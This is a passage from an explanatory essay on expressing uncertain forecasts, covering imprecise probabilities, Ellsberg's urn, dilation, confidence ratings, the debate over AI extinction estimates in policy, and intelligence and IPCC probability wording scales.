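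His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker multiplies the chance of success by the value of all the future lives, then repeatedly reduces the result to account for uncertainty. The number of lives is so large that the space charity still comes out ahead. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but gives more weight to the vaccine charity's better evidence and track record.

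Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one badly wrong probability can ruin an estimate that multiplies many together. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support paying to have one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the probability that all ten are true is 1.3%. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, that estimate is tens of thousands of times too high. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models, and he thinks expert opinion often indicates which conclusion the arguments one hasn't thought of would support.

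He is comparing ways of making decisions, and a cluster thinker may choose the vaccines without settling how likely space colonization is. To get a probability, one can weight each perspective's estimate and take the average. Suppose a detailed chain of reasoning gives a 40% chance of disaster, similar past cases suggest 3%, and experienced forecasters say 5%. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the result is 11%. The chain contributes 8 of those 11 percentage points despite its low weight, but it could never contribute more than 20. If the chain gave one in a billion instead, the result would still be 3%, for the same reason that Ord and colleagues would not accept such a figure from a single argument.

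These weights are easy to abuse, because someone who dislikes a conclusion can always judge the argument for it unreliable. Karnofsky accepts that cluster thinking is hard to explain and to criticise. He values sequence thinking because it exposes assumptions and produces new ideas, and he thinks the world needs more of it. He had resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, because he had not realised how much work had gone into arguments that looked naive.

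Cluster thinking also tends to favour what is normal, which is awkward when the question is whether something unprecedented will happen. "Experts aren't worried", "most people find this absurd" and "nothing like it has happened before" amount to little more than one perspective if the experts are unworried mainly because there is no precedent and most people are following the experts.

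## Giving a range, or declining to give a number

Suppose the forecasters who estimated 1%, 10% and 40% still disagree after discussing their estimates. The mean of those estimates is 17%. An insurer who has counted thousands of similar cases might also say 17%, and someone who hears only the number cannot tell whether it comes from counted cases or from averaging conflicting estimates.

### Ellsberg's urn

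In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described some choices in which this difference seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version in which an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and each of the other 60 is blue or yellow, but you don't know how many are blue. You draw one marble, and every winning bet pays the same prize.

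| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Not blue | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Not red | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both times they choose the bet whose chance they know. No single credence in blue fits both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that P(blue) is below 1/3. Yellow wins both of the "not" bets, so they differ only in whether you win on blue or on red, and preferring "not red" therefore implies that P(blue) is above 1/3.

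People may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. This suspicion is sensible outside a laboratory, and someone with ordinary credences could share it. Some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than people usually assume. People may also be responding to how little they know about blue, which a single credence does not show.

### Sets of probabilities

A set of probabilities contains every probability that the evidence leaves open. For blue, the set runs from 0 to 2/3. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley argued that such a set can be the right response to thin evidence. Levi thought that, on some evidence, choosing one number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

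Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes it attractive to give a range instead of a single number, although he rejects that view. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? You have no statistics about such bags and no theory of such strangers, and the possibilities have no obvious symmetry. A credence of exactly 54% seems absurd, and a faster computer would not help you find a better one. You might instead say the probability is between 10% and 80%.

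Joyce compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact credence in everything, and you believe whatever all the members agree on. When evidence arrives, each member revises her credences in the usual way.

Defenders of single credences can point out that if you know how much weight each member of the set deserves, you can take the weighted average and get a single number again. But the set is meant for people who have no basis for choosing weights. Defenders also say, correctly, that differences in knowledge show up in how people respond to new evidence, as they did with the bent coin, but this gives nobody a reason to prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue.

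Averaging experts' probabilities can also produce a belief that none of them holds. Suppose two experts agree that events X and Y are independent. One gives each event a 1/3 chance, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, or about 28%. But their average for each event alone is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. Under the averaged probabilities, the events are therefore dependent, which both experts deny. A set containing the two experts' views preserves their agreement that the events are independent.

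Exact inputs sometimes give only a range. If one safeguard has a 60% chance of failing, another has a 70% chance, and you don't know how the failures are related, the chance that both fail is between 30% and 60%. The chance that at least one fails is between 70% and 100%. Assuming independence would give 42% and 88%, but you would have no evidence for that assumption.

### How to read a range

A range can be enough to answer some questions but not others. Suppose an engineer says a new type of chemical plant has a 30% to 80% chance of a serious leak within ten years. The owners compare this range with the thresholds for several decisions, using the cost-loss rule where money is at stake.

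| Question | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth buying a cheap alarm system? | 20% | Yes, at every probability in the range |
| Is a leak more likely than not? | 50% | Open |
| Is it worth moving the neighbouring village? | 90% | No, at every probability in the range |

The owners can buy the alarm without settling whether a leak is more likely than not. If a decision has a threshold of 60%, which falls inside their range, they need either more evidence or a further principle, such as preparing for the worst case. The range at least shows that evidence would help if it could bring the top below 60% or the bottom above it.

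Overlapping ranges can still support a firm comparison. Suppose the plant's chance of a leak depends mainly on how corrosive a new chemical is. A second plant uses the same chemical in thinner pipes, so its chance is 5 percentage points higher however corrosive the chemical is. The first plant's range is 30% to 80%, and the second's is 35% to 85%. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the second plant is certainly more likely to leak. The two ranges alone don't show this, so a forecaster should also state the comparison.

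The ends of two ranges also can't simply be added. Blue and yellow both have an upper limit of 2/3, but the chance of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3, because more blue marbles mean fewer yellow ones.

Comparing probabilities with familiar gambles can help in choosing the ends of a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. She is saying that this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

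### When evidence fails to narrow the range

If you know nothing about the stranger's bag and give the seemingly honest range of 0 to 100%, you can never learn anything from evidence that falls short of proof. The table shows how the probabilities that several members of the committee assign to a claim change after three independent pieces of evidence for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 9.

| Starting probability | After one piece | After three pieces |
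|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9 in a million | 0.07% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% |

Each of these members becomes more confident, but a set that runs from 0 to 100% also contains members who started at one in a billion, one in a trillion and so on. However strong the evidence, some will still be close to zero, so the range remains 0 to 100%, which philosophers call belief inertia.

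Walley accepted the result. He thought a model of complete ignorance was bound to be useless in practice, and that people should start with something slightly more informative. If the range starts at 10% to 90%, the three pieces of evidence narrow it to about 99% to 100%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, holding that the fully open range is never a legitimate state of belief. Another suggestion is to dismiss members who gave the evidence an extremely low probability before it arrived.

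Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem extends beyond a single unlucky starting point, while Bradley thinks it need not trouble people who use sets of probabilities. Walley's reply seems good enough for a working forecaster, but it requires someone who adopted a range because one exact number seemed arbitrary to choose two exact numbers, and that choice affects the result. Starting the lower end at 1% instead of 10% reduces its value after three pieces of evidence from 98.8% to 88%.

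### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can even make a range wider. The philosopher Roger White described a case like this one. Your range for the claim that a faraway village has a stone bridge is 20% to 90%. Someone who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, "It has a bridge" or "It has no bridge", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the coin's own markings so you can't tell which side is heads. She then tosses it, and before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%.

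The coin lands with "It has a bridge" facing up. If x is the probability that the village has a bridge, this happens in two ways: the statement is true and the coin landed heads, with probability x/2, or it is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

P(heads given "It has a bridge") = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Your probability for heads was exactly 50%, and now it is a range from 20% to 90%. If the other statement had landed face up, the range would have been 10% to 80%. So you knew before looking that you would become less sure, whichever side you saw. Philosophers call this dilation. White thinks it shows that something is wrong with sets of probabilities, because if you know what your opinion is about to become, you should arguably hold it already.

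The defence is that the two results are less similar than their ranges make them look. A committee member who is sure there is a bridge becomes sure of heads if she sees "It has a bridge" and sure of tails if she sees the other statement. She still expects her probability of heads to average 50%, as does every other member. The same thing would happen to a group of sensible people who disagreed about the bridge. A more ordinary example is a witness of unknown honesty who tells you that a coin landed heads. How much you should believe him depends on how honest he is.

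Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that becoming less opinionated as evidence comes in is rational according to a much broader class of theories. Dilation, where new evidence widens a range of probabilities, therefore does not seem to be a quirk of the theory that uses ranges. Awkwardly, though, it weakens a guarantee that holds for exact credences, that you never expect free information to make your decisions worse.

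The width of a range is a poor measure of how much someone knows. Someone who knows a coin is fair can put the chance of heads at exactly 50% without seeing a single toss. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may widen a range even though they add to the evidence. A forecaster should therefore say separately how good her evidence is.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because he sees no good account of how anyone should act on a range. Suppose your range for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing in between, and you care only about money.

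| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| A and B together | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 | $5 |

Someone with an exact credence would accept A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. With your range, the committee disagrees about each bet, and it seems permissible to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

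You could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of your range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin for an exact credence, it must also be too thin for an exact price.

Levi had already considered similar cases and accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga demands too much. Others agree that one should take at least one bet and have looked for a rule that ensures it. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose worst-case expected gain is highest.

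The rule works if you think ahead. If you had accepted A, you would also accept B, because refusing it would leave you with a worst case of −$5 and accepting it would guarantee $5. If you had refused A, you would also refuse B, because its worst case is −$7.50. So before the first offer, you are choosing between $5 and nothing. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga agrees that this rule escapes his argument, but he notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which many would find just as odd as refusing both bets. Chandler shows that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle is compatible with at least one kind of set, but not all kinds.

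People could be right to have ranges of probabilities even if no rule for acting on them is fully satisfactory. Someone who can't compare two careers will find some decisions awkward, but that doesn't show that she secretly has a preference. The practical lesson is to consider related decisions together. If one ministry turns down a programme because it pays off only if AI replaces many workers, and another turns one down because it pays off only if AI doesn't, the government may have refused a pair that was sure to do some good.

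### Several ranges with different levels of confidence

A forecaster who narrows a range risks excluding the right probability, but a wide range tells people very little. Risk analysts commonly add a rating of the knowledge behind a range. Wilson and colleagues describe a scale of strong, moderate and weak. They stress that the rating applies to the knowledge and not to the analyst, since even a careful assessment of scarce data produces weak knowledge.

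Some philosophers have proposed giving several ranges for the same outcome, nested inside each other. They had in mind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give both likelihoods and levels of confidence. The panel's 2013 report estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It gave warming of more than 6°C a probability of 0 to 10%, with medium confidence, and warming between 1.5°C and 4.5°C a probability of at least 66%, with high confidence. The second estimate implies, also with high confidence, that the probability of warming outside 1.5°C to 4.5°C, including warming of more than 6°C, is at most about a third.

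These statements are compatible on the philosophers' proposal, because it assigns confidence to a probability statement rather than to an outcome. There is good evidence that the chance of such extreme warming is below a tenth, and very strong evidence that it is below a third. This works as long as each range lies inside every range with higher confidence.

The question about the currency union might get this answer:

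| Confidence | Chance that the country leaves within ten years |
|---|---|
| Low | 8% to 15% |
| Medium | 4% to 30% |
| High | 1% to 50% |

Readers can then judge how much confidence their decisions require. A bank might rely on the low-confidence range when deciding to write an emergency plan that is worth its cost if the chance is above 5%, because a mistake would cost little. Moving its headquarters abroad might make sense only if the chance is above 60%, and even the high-confidence range is a reason not to move.

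The proposal also lets a report show that knowledge has grown even when the estimate hasn't changed. The climate panel gave the same likely range for warming, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, in 1990 and 2013, though far more research supported it in 2013. But nobody has defined "medium confidence" as precisely as 30%, so two forecasters with the same evidence may set its boundaries differently.

### Should governments use probabilities of AI extinction?

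A more radical response to thin knowledge is to refuse to use numbers for some purposes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They accept that such estimates may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

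They begin by arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and that in a liberal democracy it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability isn't a sufficient explanation without evidence behind it. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. Similarly, a government that forbids companies to publish their AI models openly needs reasons it can give to the people the ban harms.

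Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases can't justify a probability for extinction from AI, because it has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, an error insurers can tolerate. Forecasts of political events are less reliable, and estimates of extinction from AI are much less reliable still. People have compared such an extinction with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither comparison helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

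A trusted theory could make up for the missing cases. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he had worked out what the man was looking for and where it could be. Astronomers can likewise rely on a model for large asteroids. For AI, nobody has a comparable model of unknowns such as technical progress and how governments will respond.

That leaves judgement, and estimates based on it differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave answers close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions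 would not show whose estimate to trust, because it is little evidence of whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

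The way a question is worded may matter even more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of American college graduates by the same institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers told them that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two figures must be far off.

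### Replies

Defenders of these forecasts say the alternative to numbers is words, which people understand very differently. In January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "a distinct possibility". On Metaculus, the forecasters' combined probability rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Someone following the numbers could see the danger growing. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, since they think forecasts of such events are useful.

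Giving numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack by AI systems, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The last two figures imply that the chance of extinction is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate. The contradiction would have been easy to miss if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

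On the problem of the missing reference class, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the class. This is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that uniqueness comes in degrees. A better reply uses their own example. If we somehow learned for certain that aliens would arrive in twenty years, we would have no reference class and no theory of how they would behave, but we would still have good reason to prepare.

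The most damaging reply is that if the estimates are unreliable, we can't be confident that the risk is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own probability judgement about an unprecedented event when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. They promise arguments for this claim in a later essay. They could drop it and keep the argument about the burden of proof. But an opponent could reply that a government also owes an explanation to the people it exposes to a new technology, who might reasonably reject the risk. Better forecasting wouldn't answer the moral question of how to divide the burden between the two groups.

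Another reply is that decisions imply odds whether or not anyone states them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, say that one can't support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is probable enough to justify the costs. If a safety measure costs 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 200 billion, a minister who rejects it as too expensive is treating the risk as below 0.5%. This reasoning is right, but it gives only an upper limit. The minister may believe that the risk is 0.4% or one in a billion, and need not have decided which. If she rejects the measure because it violates someone's rights, her decision implies nothing about the risk.

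Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to using a range. They want policies that are compatible with many estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible, so in effect they require a policy to be worthwhile at the lower end of the range. A more cautious person would ask whether it is worthwhile at the upper end. Both sides could support a cheap measure with other benefits, such as better computer security, without agreeing on a number. If a costly measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1%, they have to argue about the evidence or about who should have the burden of proof, and quoting the experts' 3% as if it were a measurement doesn't help with either.

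### How much accuracy rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues tested the view that exact percentages are pointless even for ordinary political questions because nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, including who would win elections and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the 0–100% scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the average squared error rose.

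A forecaster who divides the probability scale into two bins can say little more than "likely" or "unlikely". Three bins correspond to low, medium and high, and American intelligence agencies use lists of phrases that divide the scale into seven.

| Forecasters | Seven bins, official widths | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
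| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy most. If a superforecaster gives 97% to something that happens, her squared error is 0.0009. Rounding to three bins changes 97% to 83% and raises the error to 0.028, about 31 times the original. A few questions with tiny original errors inflate the average percentage increase, but even the median increase in superforecasters' error was 55% with three bins. Ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven well-chosen bins.

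When Friedman and colleagues rounded probabilities below about 14% or above 86% to the nearest of seven equal bins, the whole group's median error fell slightly but its mean error rose. For superforecasters, both rose a good deal. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, about a related paper, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. So some people can tell a 2% chance from a 7% chance, but many who try may be adding noise.

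On average, the forecasts came 76 days before the question closed. Precision also helped on the study's longer-term questions, but none ran for decades, so the results are weak evidence about how finely anyone can judge the probability of extinction by 2100. The results do count against giving a range out of modesty. If a forecaster can defend 97% but says "67% to 100%", readers who take the midpoint will use the same 83% that rounding produced.

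### Choosing between a number, a range, a comparison and neither

A forecaster can start by listing the probabilities she cannot rule out and asking what rules out the rest. Ignorance alone does not make a high probability reasonable. Titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years a 5% chance, because a lower number would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If Ed wants to give a range, it should extend far below 5%, since even he knows that such eruptions are so rare that nobody has recorded one there.

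| What to give | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| A single number | The remaining probabilities are close together, or she has good reason to weight them and can take the average |
| A range | She can rule out some probabilities but has no good basis for weighting the rest |
| A comparison | She can say which of two outcomes is more likely, but not how likely either is |
| No number | She can neither rule out much of the scale nor make a useful comparison, or nobody has defined the question |

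How close together the probabilities must be before a single number will do depends on the decision. Someone who can't choose between 18% and 22% should usually say 20%. But if a dam is worth strengthening only when its yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000, the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 determines whether to strengthen it, although both are close to zero. For small risks, it is better to compare probabilities by their ratio.

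Some decisions need a single number, such as an insurer's choice of price. The forecaster can then give her best number and publish the range beside it. The number lets others score her later, and the range shows how much she might revise it if she learned more.

Keynes thought many probabilities could be compared without being measured. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes, he denied that practical judgement can put a number on every argument's probability. A comparison can be enough for a decision. If two safety measures cost the same and guard against equally harmful accidents, a company that can afford only one needs to know which accident is more likely, but not whether the chances are 2% and 1% or 20% and 10%.

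When a forecaster can't even make a comparison, she can say that the outcome is possible. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent thought one should say no more than that in such cases. She can also describe several futures, as the International AI Safety Report of 2026 does. Such a list helps people prepare, but without odds they can't use it to decide how much to spend on each future. They can still look for measures that would be worthwhile in most of the futures or easy to reverse. The forecaster can also help by naming the evidence that would let her give a range, such as a year of inspections at the chemical plant or a test that predicted how the last three AI systems behaved in use.

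## Wording the judgement

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

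In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

### Kent's table of odds

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to give such phrases fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases but soon saw that their evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. So they started from the odds instead and settled on five levels, which Kent published in 1964.

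| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2% to 12% |

The ranges leave small gaps, so no phrase covers a 15% chance. Kent also wanted readers to notice how much doubt a phrase leaves. If analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane, they would mean there was about a one in four chance that he would try.

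"Possible" isn't in the table because Kent reserved it for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible, and for which nobody can give odds. A three-legged horse could win a race, but the odds against it are clearly overwhelming, so a writer should give the odds rather than call a win "possible".

Kent's first rule was not to modify the word "possibility". An adjective, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility", hints at odds the writer has avoided stating. President Biden's remark about an invasion of Ukraine broke this rule. Kent also warned that readers who see too many trivial possibilities will stop preparing for the important ones.

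Even other analysts used "possible" differently. The specialists who interpreted aerial photographs called a building a "possible" barracks, for example, if that was a reasonable reading and more likely than any other. They should have written "probable" according to Kent's table.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They added that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully he defined it. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate.

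### What "likely" means on five scales

Several organisations have since adopted tables like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives one for all US intelligence agencies in its directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested NATO's scale.

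| Scale | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Phrase for 58% | Phrase for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% | 20–40% | Chances about even | Probable |
| ODNI (ICD 203) | 55–80% | 20–45% | Likely | Very likely |
| UK government | About 55–75% | About 25–35% | Likely | Highly likely |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| NATO | 60–90% | 10–40% | Even chance | Likely |

A 58% chance counts as likely on the scales used by American and British analysts, but not on those used by climate scientists and NATO analysts. Anyone who uses a word like "likely" therefore needs to say which scale it comes from.

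The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" (90% to 100%), though a new reader may well assume that "likely" stops at 90%. The British ranges have gaps instead. "Realistic possibility" ends just below 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%, so a British analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has no standard phrase for that. The UK government does allow other wording if the analyst explains it.

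A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the American scale. The writer would prefer broader categories, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But the scale doesn't require such precision, since "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. And rounding political forecasts to three broader categories lost far more accuracy than rounding them to the official seven.

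### Likelihood and confidence

British analysts give a likelihood and also rate their confidence in the basis for it as high, moderate or low. They consider the quality of their information, how carefully they have examined it, and how complicated and changeable the situation is. The UK government also has them explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

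The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. To choose one, its authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance. Authors may also give a likelihood if they know enough.

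| What the authors know | What they may give |
|---|---|
| Very little about what determines the quantity, or no way to measure it | Only a summary, such as "limited evidence, low agreement" |
| Whether a change is up or down, but not how big it is | Confidence, if possible |
| Its rough size, to within a factor of ten or so | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
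| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, with high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, with high or very high confidence |

The first row resembles the cases for which Kent reserved "possible". The authors should still explain what the outcome depends on and which signs to watch for. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

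These rules are hard to apply because the guidance seems inconsistent. According to its table, authors need high confidence to give a likelihood for an event. But elsewhere the guidance only notes that they may omit the confidence level when it is high, which suggests that they may also give likelihoods with less confidence. The panel's 2013 report did this in its estimate for extreme warming, which had only medium confidence.

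In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood studied the wording of three later IPCC reports (on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice) and interviewed IPCC authors, who described persistent confusion about the scales. Critics had made similar complaints about the panel's fifth assessment. This is good evidence that even specialists find the system difficult, but it doesn't show how often they choose the wrong label. When Janzwood wrote, the IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010. It is unclear whether new guidance will apply to the current seventh assessment, so readers will need to check which definitions it uses.

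To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". It is safer to write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because three independent sources support it."

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in which it added a percentage to some of its judgements, along with an A, B or C to show how far the analyst trusted the sources. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reports that the agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages. The people who replied may have been unusually interested in the experiment. Still, readers can't tell from a bare "C" what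 is wrong with the sources, which is a good reason to explain a confidence rating in a sentence.

### What readers think the words mean

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers understand the American scale as intended. The 924 participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers had in mind.

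The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one by dividing the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered. For example, if "likely" officially means 55% to 80% and someone answers 60% to 90%, the ranges share 20 of the 35 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 57%.

| What people saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
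|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the official table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up showing the numbers | 40% | 65% |
| Words followed by the numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table helped so little partly because fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. If Kent had got his table into every estimate, many readers would probably have ignored it too.

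This way of measuring overlap penalises people who give narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 70% scores only 40%, even though that whole range is inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't penalise such answers. Agreement was higher for every format, but putting the numbers in the sentence helped about as much as in the original analysis.

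David Budescu and colleagues had already found a similar effect with sentences from IPCC reports. According to Wintle and colleagues, people in one of these studies took "likely" to mean 54% on average and "unlikely" to mean 44%. The official definitions, which two-thirds of the participants had access to, are at least 66% for "likely" and at most 33% for "unlikely". Only 21% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges when the words appeared without numbers, compared with 30% when the numbers were printed beside them. Adding the numbers also helped in a later study with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

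Even 30% is low, perhaps partly because the ranges overlap. People's interpretations also varied with their beliefs about climate change. Another team found that giving both ends of a range helps. People's estimates were less drawn towards 50% when they read "66–100%" than when they read "greater than 66%".

Mandel and Irwin tested whether the words are necessary. They gave 1,202 people an intelligence forecast of how likely it was that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. Some people saw only the word "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the word with NATO's numerical range beside it, and others saw only the range. By their measure, agreement with the official range was 40% for words alone, 72% for words with numbers and 75% for numbers alone. The last two figures are too close to show that either format is better, so adding words to the numbers had no detectable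 benefit.

Among people who saw the words without numbers, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50%, compared with about 3% of those who saw only numbers. Some may have been repeating the "half" in the forecast, so people may understand the words better in other sentences. But every version of the forecast mentioned half of the civilians, and people who saw a range were much less likely to answer 50%.

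*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, reports on his online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgements about probability phrases. They gave each phrase a percentage and chose the more probable of two phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of percentages. The phrase often appears in headlines, and in British intelligence reports it officially means about 40% to just under 50%. The UK government chose its terms to match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but even a good match to the average doesn't help much when readers differ so widely.

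People who took an online quiz about probability split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Some also contradicted themselves, choosing one phrase as the more probable and later giving it the lower percentage. Quiz-takers are not a random sample of readers, but it seems unlikely that everyone else uses these phrases more consistently.

### The case for using words anyway

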